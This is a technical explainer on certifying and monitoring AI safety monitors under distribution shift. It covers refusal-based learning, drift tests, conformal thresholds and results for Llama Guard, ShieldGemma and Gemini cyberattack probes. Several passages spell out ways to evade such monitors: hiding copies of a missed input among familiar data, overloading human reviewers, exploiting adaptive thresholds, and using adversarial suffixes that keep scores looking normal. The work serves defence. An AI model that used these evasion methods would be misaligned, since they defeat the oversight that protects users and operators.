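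Now suppose that all 1,000 training inputs were harmless and the trained monitor never raises an alarm. A candidate that raises an alarm on every input of 1 or more also fits the training data, but it disagrees with the monitor on 300 of the 1,000 new inputs. Rejectron therefore refuses every input of 1 or more. In the next round, no candidate disagrees with the monitor on more than one or two of the remaining inputs, so the algorithm stops. It has refused 30% of the new inputs and almost none of the familiar ones.

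Which inputs Rejectron refuses depends on the class C as well as the data. If harmful inputs might form an interval, the original training data show that it starts near 0.6 but not where it ends. In one candidate the interval ends at 1 and in another it ends at 2, so Rejectron refuses the 300 inputs that the monitor had flagged when C contained only thresholds. A larger class is more likely to contain f, but it also leads to more refusals.

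An attacker can also hide among familiar inputs. Suppose the true threshold is 0.599 and the attacker discovers that the monitor misses an input of 0.5995. If 100 of the 1,000 new inputs are copies of it, a candidate with its threshold just above 0.598 disagrees with the monitor on all of them. The copies are more than 5% of the new inputs, so Rejectron refuses everything between that candidate's threshold and 0.600, which includes only about 0.2% of familiar inputs. If the attacker sends 40 copies, they make up 4% of the new inputs, and the monitor misses them all without violating the guarantee.

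### How much data the guarantee takes

If f belongs to C, errors on the new inputs that Rejectron has already examined are certain not to exceed γ. The limit on refusals depends on sample size. With γ = 5% and the class of thresholds, a theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues limits refusals of ordinary inputs to 44% with 1,000 training and 1,000 new inputs, and to 5.8% with 10,000 of each, both with 95% confidence. The bound is loose here, since the examples above had almost no such refusals. It holds even against an attacker who chooses the new inputs after seeing the monitor's weights.

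Another theorem covers future inputs from Q. If the VC dimension of C is d, and the builders have n labelled inputs from P and n unlabelled ones from Q, then with 95% confidence

$$\mathrm{ref}_P\le\gamma,\qquad \mathrm{err}_Q\le 2\gamma,\qquad \gamma=\sqrt{\frac{8d\ln(2n)}{n}}+\frac{46}{n}.$$

A threshold on a line needs about 38,000 familiar inputs and as many new ones to refuse at most 5% of familiar inputs and be wrong on at most 10% of new ones. A linear probe with 5,000 weights needs about 325 million of each.

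Better analysis could reduce the constants but not the general rate, because Goldwasser and colleagues show that for some classes every method needs on the order of d/γ² labelled inputs. For these classes, it also needs as many unlabelled inputs if an attacker chooses the batch. Ordinary learning without a shift needs only about d/γ labelled inputs, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is 20 times fewer at γ = 5%.

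These theorems also assume that some rule in C labels everything correctly. If the best rule is wrong on 5% of the inputs from both P and Q, no method can guarantee that the error rate on Q and the refusal rate on P are both below √(0.05/8), or 7.9%, however much data it has.

The labelling rule must also stay the same. Rejectron may not refuse anything after a concept shift, such as the aviation authority's new minimum distance. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest detecting illegal images as an application where the assumption is reasonable, because the relevant law depends only on the image. They add that the law itself may change.

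### A test with repeated and capital letters

Goldwasser and colleagues used handwriting to test a simplified version that needs no labels to decide what to refuse. They trained one classifier to recognise eight lower-case letters and a second to distinguish training inputs from new ones, then refused whatever looked clearly new. In the first test set, half of the images were ordinary letters. For the other half, an attacker found one misclassified image of each letter and made 3,000 copies of it, each with a single pixel changed very slightly. In the second, half of the letters were capitals.

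With a suitable refusal cut-off, the method made few errors on both test sets and refused few ordinary letters. SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns its refusal rule from the training data alone, did very well on the second set, where it refused most of the capitals. On the first set, it refused 24% of all images, only slightly more than the 21% of ordinary letters it refused, and it got the copied letters wrong.

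The simplified version doesn't have Rejectron's guarantee. A classifier that separates old inputs from new ones may miss a dense cluster of attacks within the familiar data if it isn't flexible enough to isolate it. It can also refuse inputs unnecessarily. In the example with a threshold at 0.600, inputs above 1 are clearly new, but their correct label follows from the class.

### Accepting or rejecting a whole test set

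Rejectron depends on a procedure that finds the classifier with the fewest errors on an arbitrary data set. For linear classifiers with many input coordinates, nobody knows a fast way to do this. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, obtained faster algorithms by asking for less. The learner examines a collection of unlabelled inputs from Q and either rejects all of it or accepts it and produces a classifier. Two conditions must hold with high probability:

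- If the learner accepts, the classifier is wrong on at most a share γ of inputs from Q.
- If the inputs from Q have the same distribution as those from P, the learner accepts.

The first condition protects the operator for every possible Q, and the second prevents the learner from rejecting everything. Neither condition requires the learner to accept when Q differs slightly from P.

One algorithm compares moments, which are averages of products of coordinates, such as the average of x₁² or of x₁x₂. It rejects if any moment up to degree k differs noticeably between the new inputs and P. Otherwise it fits a polynomial of degree k to the training labels and uses the polynomial's sign as the verdict. This works because the squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. If the relevant moments match, two polynomials that are close on P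 are also close on Q. The true rule isn't a polynomial, so the proof requires it to lie between two polynomials that are close on P.

The number of moments grows quickly with their degree. A probe that reads 5,000 activations has about 12.5 million moments of degree 2 and 26 trillion of degree 4. Klivans and colleagues found a faster method for linear classifiers whose training inputs follow a normal distribution. Their method locates the boundary between the two classes precisely enough that few training inputs fall in the uncertain region around it, then checks that few new inputs do. It uses moments only when nearly all training labels are the same, because the boundary is then too far from the data to locate.

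Some rules have no fast test. If inputs have p coordinates and the harmful ones form a convex region, ordinary learning under a normal distribution takes time of about 2^√p, but Klivans and colleagues prove that any method meeting their two conditions takes time exponential in p.

They also consider labels that no rule in the class predicts perfectly, or that change between P and Q. The limit on the error then becomes a multiple of λ plus γ, where λ is again the smallest total error of any single rule on P and Q. They prove that the limit must depend on λ, so a test on the inputs can't replace the assumption that the correct labels stay much the same.

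### Tolerating a small shift

A test of this kind can reject a whole collection because of a few inputs. Suppose familiar inputs follow the standard normal distribution, which has a variance of 1, and a faulty sensor gives one new input in 10,000 a value of 100. The variance of the new inputs is then about 2, so a test that compares variances rejects all 10,000 inputs, even though the total variation distance between the familiar and new distributions is only 0.01%.

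*Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) removes such outliers first. Its algorithm looks for a polynomial whose average square is much larger on the new inputs than on P. It then refuses every input on which that square exceeds a cut-off, chosen so that nearly all the refused inputs are outliers. It repeats this until no such polynomial remains. In the example, the polynomial is x, and refusing inputs with x² > 100 removes the faulty reading and essentially no familiar inputs. It is enough that the average squares on the remaining inputs aren't too large, so their moments don't have to match those of P.

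This gives two kinds of guarantee. One learner still accepts or rejects the whole collection but accepts whenever the total variation distance is at most a small multiple of γ. The other refuses individual inputs, as Rejectron does, and is the first such method whose running time isn't exponential in the number of coordinates, p. The table gives the running times, where O(·) leaves out constant factors and Õ(·) also leaves out logarithmic ones.

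| True rule and training inputs | Accept or reject a whole set, tolerating a small shift | Refuse individual inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, perfect labels, normal inputs | p^O(log 1/γ) | p^O(log 1/γ) |
| Linear, imperfect labels, normal or random binary inputs | p^Õ(1/γ²) | p^Õ(1/γ⁴) |
| Decision tree with s leaves, imperfect labels, random binary inputs | p^O(log(s/γ)) | p^O(log(s/γ)) |

For a linear probe with perfect labels and γ = 5%, the exponent is about 3 if we ignore the constant, which gives 5,000³, or 125 billion, steps. With imperfect labels, the exponent is 400 or 160,000, which makes the computation infeasible. These algorithms also need training inputs with a convenient distribution, and nobody has shown that a language model's activations follow one. According to Goel and colleagues, researchers believe that without such an assumption, refusing individual inputs takes exponential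 time even for linear rules. For now, builders can use the theorems mainly to see which combinations of assumptions could work.

### Certifying the verdicts that remain

Another approach certifies only the verdicts that a system is confident enough to give. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a gate that accepts a prediction if its confidence score reaches a threshold and refuses otherwise. Precision is the share of accepted predictions that are correct, and coverage is the share of traffic that receives an accepted prediction. The researchers fix a starting threshold in advance and test it on fresh labelled data, using exact binomial limits like those in the first section. They then lower it step by step and keep the last value that passed before the first failure. If the first test fails, the gate refuses everything.

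Labeling is the main burden. To certify a precision of 90% with 95% confidence, the gate needs at least 29 answered test cases, all of them correct. If its true error rate is 5%, it needs 179 cases for an 80% chance of passing. To certify 50 groups of users at once, with an 80% chance for each, it needs 450 cases per group. If the true error rate is 9%, close to the limit of 10%, it needs 13,407 per group.

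Even without a shift, a strict precision target can make the gate refuse most inputs. When Priye and colleagues applied the gate to a language model's tool calls, certified coverage was 100% at a target precision of 70%, 79% at 80%, and 17% at 90%. A classifier of abusive comments still covered 97% of traffic at the 90% target.

The certificate applies only to the distribution that the certification data came from. To see what happens under other distributions, the researchers trained five models to recognise what users want from a digital assistant and repeated the experiment 30 times with each. In the first kind of shift, requests that the assistant can't handle rose to 30% of the traffic. Precision at the old threshold was then only 75.3%, below the 90% target. In the second, the requests stayed the same, but the researchers turned a share of the confident correct predictions into errors.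 This is a concept shift, so no analysis of the inputs can reveal it.

| Shift | Response | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported requests rise to 30% | Reweight with the exact proportions | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| Unsupported requests rise to 30% | Reweight with estimated proportions | 86.7% | 68.7% |
| Correct predictions become errors, 5% severity | Certify again with new labels | 91.3% | 51.7% |
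| Correct predictions become errors, 10% severity | Certify again with new labels | none certified | 0% |

Exact reweighting met the target by refusing more than half of the traffic. Estimated weights refused less traffic but missed the target. At 10% severity, none of the repetitions produced a certificate, probably because even the most confident predictions now had an error rate near the 10% limit and no threshold could separate a safe group. Total refusal is the right outcome here, but it happened only because the researchers had labels from after the shift. Without them, the old threshold would have stayed in use.

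Precision in this sense combines the two error rates, as accuracy does, so a monitor's builders shouldn't target it. They should apply the same binomial test to labelled attacks and certify the share that the monitor lets through. Refused attacks are a separate outcome, whose effect depends on what happens to them next.

### What refusals cost a monitor

PQ learning limits refusals on P. On Q, Goldwasser and colleagues can offer only

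$$\mathrm{ref}_Q\le\mathrm{ref}_P+\mathrm{TV}(P,Q),$$

where TV is the total variation distance. If P and Q don't overlap, this allows the monitor to refuse everything. No method could promise much less, because sometimes refusing is the only safe response to inputs whose labels the training data don't determine. A stronger limit applies to the parts of Q that resemble P. Among inputs that are at most twice as common under Q as under P, the refusals make up at most 2·ref_P of all new inputs.

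Suppose the chatbot monitor refuses 1% of familiar prompts and passes them to human reviewers. On a normal day with 100,000 prompts, the reviewers receive 1,000, which take about 33 hours of work at two minutes each. If the company then launches the chatbot in another country and 30% of its prompts are in a new language, the monitor may refuse up to 31,000 prompts a day, which would take more than 1,000 hours to review. An attacker could cause a similar overload by sending many strange but harmless prompts.

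The second check also makes mistakes. If the monitor lets through 1% of attacks and refuses 31%, and reviewers miss 10% of the refused ones, the combined miss rate is 1% + 0.31 × 10%, or 4.1%. If the reviewers are overwhelmed and the operator lets refused prompts through, the miss rate is 32%. If the operator blocks them instead, every refused harmless prompt is in effect a false alarm. Goldwasser and colleagues also warn that refusals can fall unevenly on groups that are rare in the training data, and recommend collecting more representative data where possible. One such group could be users who write in an uncommon language.

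Like every bound on the error over all traffic, this one is also weak when attacks are rare. If attacks are 0.1% of prompts, err_Q must be at most 0.005% to guarantee that the monitor misses no more than 5% of attacks. Even for a single threshold on a line, the formula above then requires about 350 billion labelled prompts and as many unlabelled ones.

Timing is also a problem, because Rejectron has to see a batch of new inputs before it can decide what to refuse. It can then apply its refusal rule immediately, but only to further inputs from the same Q. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest running the check daily and flagging refused cases for later inspection. This may be acceptable for a chatbot if the operator can still suspend an attacker's account the next day. An aircraft on its final approach needs a verdict within seconds, too soon for a reviewer, so a refusal has to trigger a fixed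 action such as aborting the landing. If fog makes the monitor refuse every approach, the runway is effectively closed. The operator of either system therefore has to decide before deployment how many refusals the second check can handle and what the system does with the rest.

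## Detecting in operation that the guarantee has lapsed

A certificate's bound does not change when the data leave its shift set. If attackers adopt a technique that the builders never considered, the chatbot monitor may miss half of all attacks while its operator still relies on a bound of 11.3%. The operator therefore needs a separate test of the live stream to warn when the guarantee no longer holds. The most direct tests compare the monitor's verdicts with correct labels. Others need few labels or none, but some can miss a serious failure however much data they use.

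### Checking every day without accumulating false warnings

An operator who runs an ordinary test on fresh data every day, with a 5% chance of a false warning each time, should expect one about every 20 days. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) show in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* that recalculating a standard confidence limit as data accumulate causes the same problem. In their simulation, the false-warning rate quickly exceeded the intended 10%. Dividing the 10% among all the checks restored the guarantee but made the limits looser, which delays detection of a real change.

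Their own test uses a confidence limit that holds at all times simultaneously:

1. It calculates an upper limit on the monitor's error rate under P from held-out data.
2. It adds a tolerance, which is the largest rise that the operator will accept.
3. After each new labelled case, it updates a lower limit on the running error rate, the average over all cases so far.
4. It gives a warning when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit plus the tolerance.

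If the running error rate never exceeds the nominal rate plus the tolerance, the probability of ever getting a warning is at most the sum of the two limits' error probabilities. This bound holds however and whenever the distribution changes, as long as the labelled cases are independent.

For the chatbot monitor, the upper limit on the miss rate is 6.3%. A tolerance of 5 percentage points matches a total variation radius of 5%, so the test gives a warning above 11.3%, which is also the certificate's bound. A warning then means that the attack distribution has shifted by more than that radius, that another assumption has failed, or that one of the two 95% limits was wrong.

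This test ignores harmless shifts. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried it on handwritten digits with motion blur, zigzag lines or a change of position. Only the change of position consistently caused warnings, although it is arguably the least harmful of the three to a person. On photographs with three levels of fog, only the thickest fog consistently caused warnings.

### The running limit on five weeks of data

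A simple version of the lower limit, with 95% confidence, is

$$L_t=\bar m_t-\frac{\ln 20}{a\,t}-\frac{a}{8},$$

where t is the number of labelled attacks so far, m̄ₜ is the share of them that the monitor missed, and a is a positive number fixed in advance.

The proof treats the data as a series of bets. A gambler who starts with one coin and plays only fair games has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding 20 coins. If the chance were higher, stopping at 20 would give the gambler more than one coin on average. The proof constructs a bet whose winnings grow when misses exceed their expected number. With at least 95% probability, the bet's value always stays below 20, and rearranging that inequality gives the formula.

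Suppose the operator learns the correct labels of 20 randomly chosen attacks a week, and a new attack technique appears in week 3. With a = 0.5, the limit changes as follows.

| Week | Labelled attacks so far | Misses so far | Running miss rate | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1 | 5.0% | 0% |
| 2 | 40 | 2 | 5.0% | 0% |
| 3 | 60 | 10 | 16.7% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 80 | 19 | 23.8% | 10.0% |
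| 5 | 100 | 27 | 27.0% | 14.8% |

The operator gets a warning at the end of week 5, three weeks after the new technique appeared. If 100 attacks arrive each day, 2,100 arrive in those three weeks. The monitor missed 25 of the 60 labelled attacks, so it probably missed about 875 of the 2,100, compared with 105 at the nominal miss rate.

Podkopaev and Ramdas found that limits based more directly on betting detect harmful shifts sooner. One such test starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.887 after each miss and by 0.887 after each catch, and gives a warning when it reaches 20. If the monitor misses exactly 11.3% of attacks, the stake stays the same on average. On the same data, the stake is 0.04 after week 2, 1.4 after week 3 and 116 after week 4, so the warning comes a week earlier. But the proof requires the chance of a miss to be at most 11.3% for every attack, while the limit in the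 table also works for the average of a changing miss rate.

According to *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023), the expected delay is shorter the more the shift raises the average loss. For the formula above, with the best choice of *a* and no earlier data, it takes about 150 labelled attacks to detect an excess of 10 percentage points over the warning level, and about 600 to detect an excess of 5 points.

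### Recent failures hidden by a long average

Earlier successes can make the running miss rate slow to rise. Suppose the monitor missed 5% of its first 1,000 labelled attacks and now misses 23%. The running miss rate passes 11.3% only after another 539 labelled attacks, and the lower limit passes it later still. Single observations are noisy, but averages can hide local failures, as Cano, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) describe in *Monitoring Discounted Sum Properties*. They study averages that give recent observations more weight, and prove that stronger guarantees over time make the verdicts less precise.

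Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every observation and giving a warning as soon as any test does. The guarantee then concerns the average time to a false warning. With an error probability of 5% per test, that average could be as short as 20 labelled attacks. Guaranteeing an average of at least 1,000 requires lowering the error probability to 0.1%, and detection then takes about 2.3 times as many labelled attacks.

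Missed attacks are also hard to find. On a normal day, the chatbot monitor raises no alarm on about 99,000 harmless prompts and 5 attacks. A team that reviews a random 1,000 of these prompts each day would find one missed attack about every 20 days. Even if the miss rate rose to 50%, the team would find only one every two days.

### Combining a few labels with many predictions

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the need for correct labels by having a second model label most of the cases and using a small number of correct labels to remove that model's bias. Suppose the second model's labels imply that the deployed model's error rate is 8% on 1,500 unlabelled cases. On 100 cases with correct labels, the second model's labels imply 10%, but the true rate is 12%. The second model therefore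 understates the error rate by 2 percentage points, so the corrected estimate for the live stream is 10%.

The corrected estimates go into the same kind of running limit as before, and the probability of ever giving a false warning is again at most the sum of two chosen error probabilities. This holds however bad the second model is, since its mistakes only make the estimate noisier. But the correct labels must come from a random sample of current cases. If the operator hears only about attacks that customers report, the correction will be biased.

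The experiments used one correctly labelled case and 15 unlabelled cases per step. In a test with increasingly noisy images, the running error rate passed its limit at step 600. The combined method gave a warning at about step 760, and the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas, which uses only the correct labels, gave one at about step 800. A method with no labels gave no warning during the test. For a language model that answered questions, the error rate passed the limit at step 280, and the same two methods gave warnings at about steps 500 and 530, respectively. Better labelling models shortened the delay. Zhang and colleagues allowed a 25% chance of a false warning, so an operator who wanted a 5% chance would have to wait longer.

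### Disagreement between plausible classifiers

Rejectron and the critic-based certificates both use disagreement between classifiers that fit the same data. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, turn this idea into D3M, a test for streams of inputs. Their model's last layer learns a probability distribution over possible outputs for each input, rather than a single output. Random draws from this distribution give alternative verdicts that are plausible given the training data. For each batch of inputs, the test records the highest rate at which any set of alternative verdicts disagrees with the model's own. It first does this for many held-out batches from P. In operation, it warns if a batch's rate would be among the top 10% of the held-out rates.

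Once running, D3M needs no labels or stored training data. With batches of 50 inputs, it detected harmful shifts 69% of the time for heart-disease records from different hospitals, 74% for the newer CIFAR-10 images and 99% for tissue images from other hospitals. With batches of 10, the rates fell to 38%, 40% and 89%. The heart-disease results varied widely between runs. D3M gave few false warnings on another set of hospital records, where the model's accuracy hardly fell over several years.

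The theoretical guarantee covers an idealised version of the method for binary classification. This version searches every classifier in a given family whose error rate under P is no higher than the model's. If none of these classifiers disagrees with the model more often on the new data, the false-warning rate can stay close to the chosen level, given enough data. The guarantee also covers detection of harmful shifts under certain assumptions, including that the correct labelling rule hasn't changed.

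Without that assumption, no label-free test can work. After a concept shift such as the aviation authority's new minimum distance, a test that uses only the inputs is no more likely to give a warning than it was before the shift, even with unlimited data.

D3M can also miss a rise in error when the labelling rule stays the same, because it compares only the highest disagreement rates. Suppose the model is wrong on 5% of the data from P, and an alternative classifier is wrong on a different 5%, so they disagree on 10%. On the new data, the model is wrong on 10% and the alternative is always right, so they again disagree on 10%. If no other classifier in the search disagrees with the model more often on either dataset, the test detects no change, although the model's error rate has doubled. Nguyen and colleagues assume that the search includes the correct labelling rule, which disagrees with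 the model exactly as often as the model is wrong. In this example, an error rate above 10% on the new data would therefore always increase the highest disagreement rate.

Very flexible classifiers cause the opposite problem. They can disagree about almost any unfamiliar input, so their disagreement may trigger a warning even when the model handles the shift correctly.

### Betting that the order of the data doesn't matter

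A conformal martingale tests whether a stream is exchangeable. It ranks each new case against all the earlier ones by how unusual it is and converts the rank into a p-value, which is near 0 for a very unusual case. If the data are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The test bets against this by multiplying its stake by

$$\kappa\,p^{\kappa-1},$$

where κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. This factor averages 1 when p is spread evenly, so the bet is fair. With κ = 0.3, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the stake by 7.5 and a p-value of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.49. A warning at a stake of 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever being false. The test needs no labels if it ranks cases by the monitor's own scores.

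This test cannot detect a shift that occurs before the first observation. If every case comes from the same Q, the stream is exchangeable, and the stake does not tend to grow however long the test runs. Podkopaev and Ramdas confirmed this in simulations of a shift that lowered accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. When 100 cases from P preceded the shift, only a small fraction of the tests detected it. The stake can also shrink after a change, because the new data gradually become the standard of comparison. Slow drifts were hard to detect too, and the test responded similarly to harmless and harmful ones.

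### A threshold that adapts to its own errors

The operator could also keep adjusting the monitor's threshold instead of waiting for a warning. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced this approach, called adaptive conformal inference, in 2021. Their method adjusts the target rate used to calculate the threshold, but the logic is easier to follow if we imagine adjusting the threshold directly.

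Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1 and the target miss rate is 5%. After each caught attack, the operator raises the threshold by 0.0005, and after each missed one lowers it by 0.0095. One miss therefore cancels 19 catches. If the threshold falls to 0, the monitor catches everything and the threshold can only rise. If it passes 1, the monitor misses everything and the threshold can only fall. Since its total movement can't exceed about 1.01, the miss rate m̄ₙ over n attacks satisfies

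$$\left|\bar m_n-5\%\right|\le\frac{1.01}{0.01\,n}=\frac{101}{n}.$$

After 10,000 attacks, the miss rate is between 4% and 6%, whatever the attackers do. No shift set or independence assumption is necessary.

But the result does not limit the miss rate on any single day. Suppose the threshold starts at 0.01 and attackers send 100 obvious attacks a day for 19 days. The monitor catches all 1,900, and the threshold rises to 0.96. On day 20, the attackers send 100 attacks that score 0. The threshold falls after each miss but stays above 0 throughout, so the monitor misses all 100. The miss rate over the 20 days is still exactly 5%, as intended.

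The method also needs the correct label of every attack, including those the monitor missed. If the operator learns only about caught attacks, the threshold rises after each one and never falls, so the monitor gets steadily worse. The method does not limit false alarms, and a threshold near 0 would flag almost every harmless prompt.

### Shift detection for four safety classifiers

In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested how quickly a shift in the prompts sent to language models can be detected from changes in a safety classifier's scores. The study used four classifiers, including Meta's Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma. Each stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from one of five collections: paraphrased harmful prompts, prompts in mixed languages, harmful passages in long conversations, real jailbreaks,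 and prompts with adversarial suffixes (strings that an algorithm optimises to lower the classifier's score). The four classifiers, five collections, two window sizes and 20 random repetitions gave 800 combinations.

The test calculated the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest difference between the cumulative distributions of two sets of scores. It compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with the first 100 or 200 in the stream, and gave a warning when the statistic exceeded a threshold set using 50 harmless streams. Leong counted a detection only if the warning came after the shift began and the test gave no warning on a matching harmless stream. The test met both conditions in 694 of 800 combinations, or 86.8%. It eventually gave a warning in all 800, so the other 106 failed because it warned before the shift or on the matching harmless stream.

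With a window of 100 scores, the mean delay was 39.7 prompts. The delay depended strongly on the classifier and the type of shift. Averaged over both window sizes, it ranged from about 24 prompts for one classifier with real jailbreaks to 94 for Llama Guard with mixed languages.

Leong cautions that the test detects changes in scores, which can occur without a loss of accuracy. The new prompts were mostly harmful and the earlier ones harmless, so even a perfect classifier's scores would have changed. In the collection of long conversations, the test gave warnings even though the software had cut each text after 1,000 characters, so that the classifier received only harmless text in two thirds of the cases.

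Successful attacks can leave a classifier's scores looking normal. Leong selected 22 prompts whose suffixes had made one classifier rate them as safe. The test on that classifier's scores missed the shift in 38 of 40 runs because most of the attacks scored about as low as ordinary prompts. Comparing two classifiers worked better. In a larger experiment, disagreement with Llama Guard revealed 37 of 49 inputs that the attacked classifier had rated as safe.

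Ordinary variety in harmless traffic also raised the false-warning rate. It rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when Leong replaced the uniform harmless prompts with a mixture that included code, creative writing and longer conversations. Recalibrating on representative traffic reduced it to 2.6%. An operator who calibrates on a clean benchmark can therefore expect many false warnings in practice.

A conformal martingale that compared every new score with the same 500 calibration scores gave false warnings in at most 1% of harmless streams. Fixing the comparison set keeps new data from becoming the standard, but Leong doesn't prove a limit on false warnings over an unlimited run.

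### How many harmful prompts arrive before the warning

In the main experiment, nearly every prompt after the shift was harmful, so a delay of 39.7 prompts means that about 40 harmful prompts arrived before the warning. The classifier would have let through about 9 of them at a 23% miss rate and all of them at a 100% miss rate.

Real attacks usually come mixed with harmless prompts. Leong simulated such mixtures for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and CUSUM, a running total that grows when scores exceed their usual level and never falls below zero. Multiplying the detection delay, counted in prompts, by the share of prompts that are harmful gives the number of harmful prompts that arrive before a warning.

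| Test | Harmful share of traffic | Mean delay in prompts | Harmful prompts before the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | nearly 100% | 40 | 40 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 20% | 365 | 73 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 12% | 1,421 | 171 |
| CUSUM | 12% | 88 | 11 |
| CUSUM | 4% | 931 | 37 |

The figure of 171 is optimistic, because the test detected only 55% of the shifts at that level. CUSUM did much better in the simulation, but its behaviour on mixed traffic is uncertain. Its false-warning rate rose to 100% in one run and hardly changed in another, and Leong could not reconcile the two results.

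Attacks make up only 0.1% of the chatbot's prompts, a far smaller share than in any of these simulations, so even a complete change in the kind of attack would barely affect the distribution of all scores. The operator can watch that distribution for sudden floods of unusual prompts, but needs labelled attacks to learn whether the miss rate has risen.

### What a warning should trigger

After a warning based on labelled errors, the operator should stop relying on the certificate at once. The operator should prepare the response before deployment. For example, a chatbot's operator can lower the threshold, send more prompts to reviewers or suspend the functions that attackers could misuse, and an aircraft can abort the landing.

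After a warning based on inputs or scores, the operator should first check the monitor's error rate urgently, and impose temporary restrictions if a missed attack could do serious damage. If the monitor catches all of 25 independent attacks from the new distribution, the operator can again claim with 95% confidence that it misses at most 11.3% of such attacks. The 25 attacks must come from a source that doesn't depend on the monitor's verdicts, such as a random audit, because the monitor has already caught any attack found through its alarms.

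Nguyen and colleagues list possible next steps: deeper audits, retraining and shadow deployment, in which a model runs alongside the existing system without affecting its decisions. Automatic repair is risky because attackers may have planted some of the recent data and because the repair may fail without anyone noticing. Leong tested a procedure that reweights the calibration data after a warning. For three of the four classifiers, the estimated weights all fell to the same minimum, so the reweighting had almost no effect and gave no sign of failure. Simplifying the data before estimating the weights raised Llama Guard's coverage on real jailbreaks from 55.5% to 88.5%, close to the 90% target but without a guarantee.

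Once the monitor is fit for use again, the operator needs a new certificate from fresh calibration data and has to restart the stream test. Every restart adds another chance of a false warning. To keep the total chance below 5%, the operator can allow 2.5% for the first test, 1.25% for the second, and half the previous allowance for each test after that.

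## Testing monitors of language models under shift

No theorem in the earlier sections gives a useful bound when attackers move from short prompts to prompts of a million words, or when a developer replaces the language model that a probe reads. Builders can still measure how such a change affects a monitor if they keep the changed data out of training. Several studies from 2026 did this for activation probes, and the same probe often did very well on one kind of new data and very badly on another.

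### Nine test sets for the Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues trained their cyberattack probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash on 3,175 short prompts and conversations. Only 41 of these were multi-turn attacks, in which the harmful purpose emerges over several messages. They set each probe's threshold using only ordinary short prompts and short attacks.

The test used four harmless sets and five attack sets, all of which differed to some extent from the training and validation data. Even the ordinary short prompts were all about programming, unlike any of those used to set the threshold. Long prompts, publicly known jailbreaks and an automated red-team set had no counterpart in training. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens (words or word fragments), most of them program code.

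The probes differ mainly in how they combine information from a prompt's tokens. The mean probe averages the tokens' scores, while the attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others. The selected probe, which Kramár and colleagues chose for their further experiments, calculates a weighted average in every window of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest average. The hard-maximum probe has 20 scoring rules, called heads, and adds up the highest token score under each. For comparison, the last column gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reads each prompt and judges it directly.

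| Test set | Mean | Attention | Attention, trained on long prompts | Selected probe | Hard maximum, 20 heads | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *False-alarm rates* | | | | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.05% | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 1.12% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long prompts | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.17% | 1.23% | 82.14% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions | 11.41% | 10.07% | 7.04% | 6.71% | 6.04% | 14.09% |
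| Harmless security conversations | 8.20% | 3.28% | 4.92% | 11.48% | 9.84% | 19.67% |
| *Miss rates* | | | | | | |
| Short attacks | 13.69% | 9.98% | 9.40% | 8.58% | 9.51% | 8.58% |
| Long attacks | 99.13% | 87.88% | 1.34% | 3.03% | 0.0% | 6.06% |
| Multi-turn attacks | 63.32% | 35.91% | 29.34% | 26.25% | 20.85% | 13.51% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.48% | 2.40% | 3.33% | 2.41% | 7.61% | 8.74% |
| Red-team attacks | 47.56% | 43.39% | 35.50% | 42.46% | 38.52% | 20.65% |
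| **Weighted error** | 6.18% | 3.53% | 2.38% | 2.64% | 38.14% | 2.04% |

The probes' miss rates on short attacks gave little indication of their miss rates on long ones. The mean probe missed 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of long ones, and the attention probe missed 9.98% and 87.88%. Adding long prompts to the training data cut the attention probe's miss rate on long attacks to 1.34%, but training cost 22 times as much. The added data helped much less with other shifts, as the probe still missed 29.34% of multi-turn attacks and 35.50% of red-team attacks.

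Kramár and colleagues also compared probe designs on public datasets without distribution shift, such as news topics and ethical judgements, using a different language model. The attention probe was among the best on these datasets, so a team that ran only this comparison would have had good reason to choose it, even though it misses seven in eight long attacks.

### How a weighted average hides the worst result

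To rank the monitors, Kramár and colleagues combined the nine rates into one weighted error. They gave misses a weight of 5, false alarms on harmless security prompts a weight of 2, and false alarms on ordinary prompts a weight of 50. The published totals match the formula

$$\frac{5\,\bar m+2\,\bar f_{\text{security}}+50\,\bar f_{\text{ordinary}}}{57},$$

where m̄ is the average miss rate over the five attack sets and each f̄ is an average false-alarm rate over two harmless sets. For the selected probe, this is (5 × 16.5 + 2 × 9.1 + 50 × 0.97)/57, or about 2.6%.

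Each attack set therefore has only 1/57 of the total weight. The selected probe missed 42.46% of the red-team attacks, which adds 0.74 percentage points to its weighted error. If it had missed all of them, its weighted error would have been 3.65%, still lower than the 3.71% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller language model in the same comparison. A monitor that never raises an alarm would have a weighted error of 5/57, or 8.8%.

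The weighted error therefore doesn't show whether one kind of attack usually succeeds. The choice of weights also affects the threshold. In an earlier version of the analysis, misses had a weight of 1 instead of 5. The selected probe then had a weighted error of only 0.88%, although it missed 69.61% of the red-team attacks.

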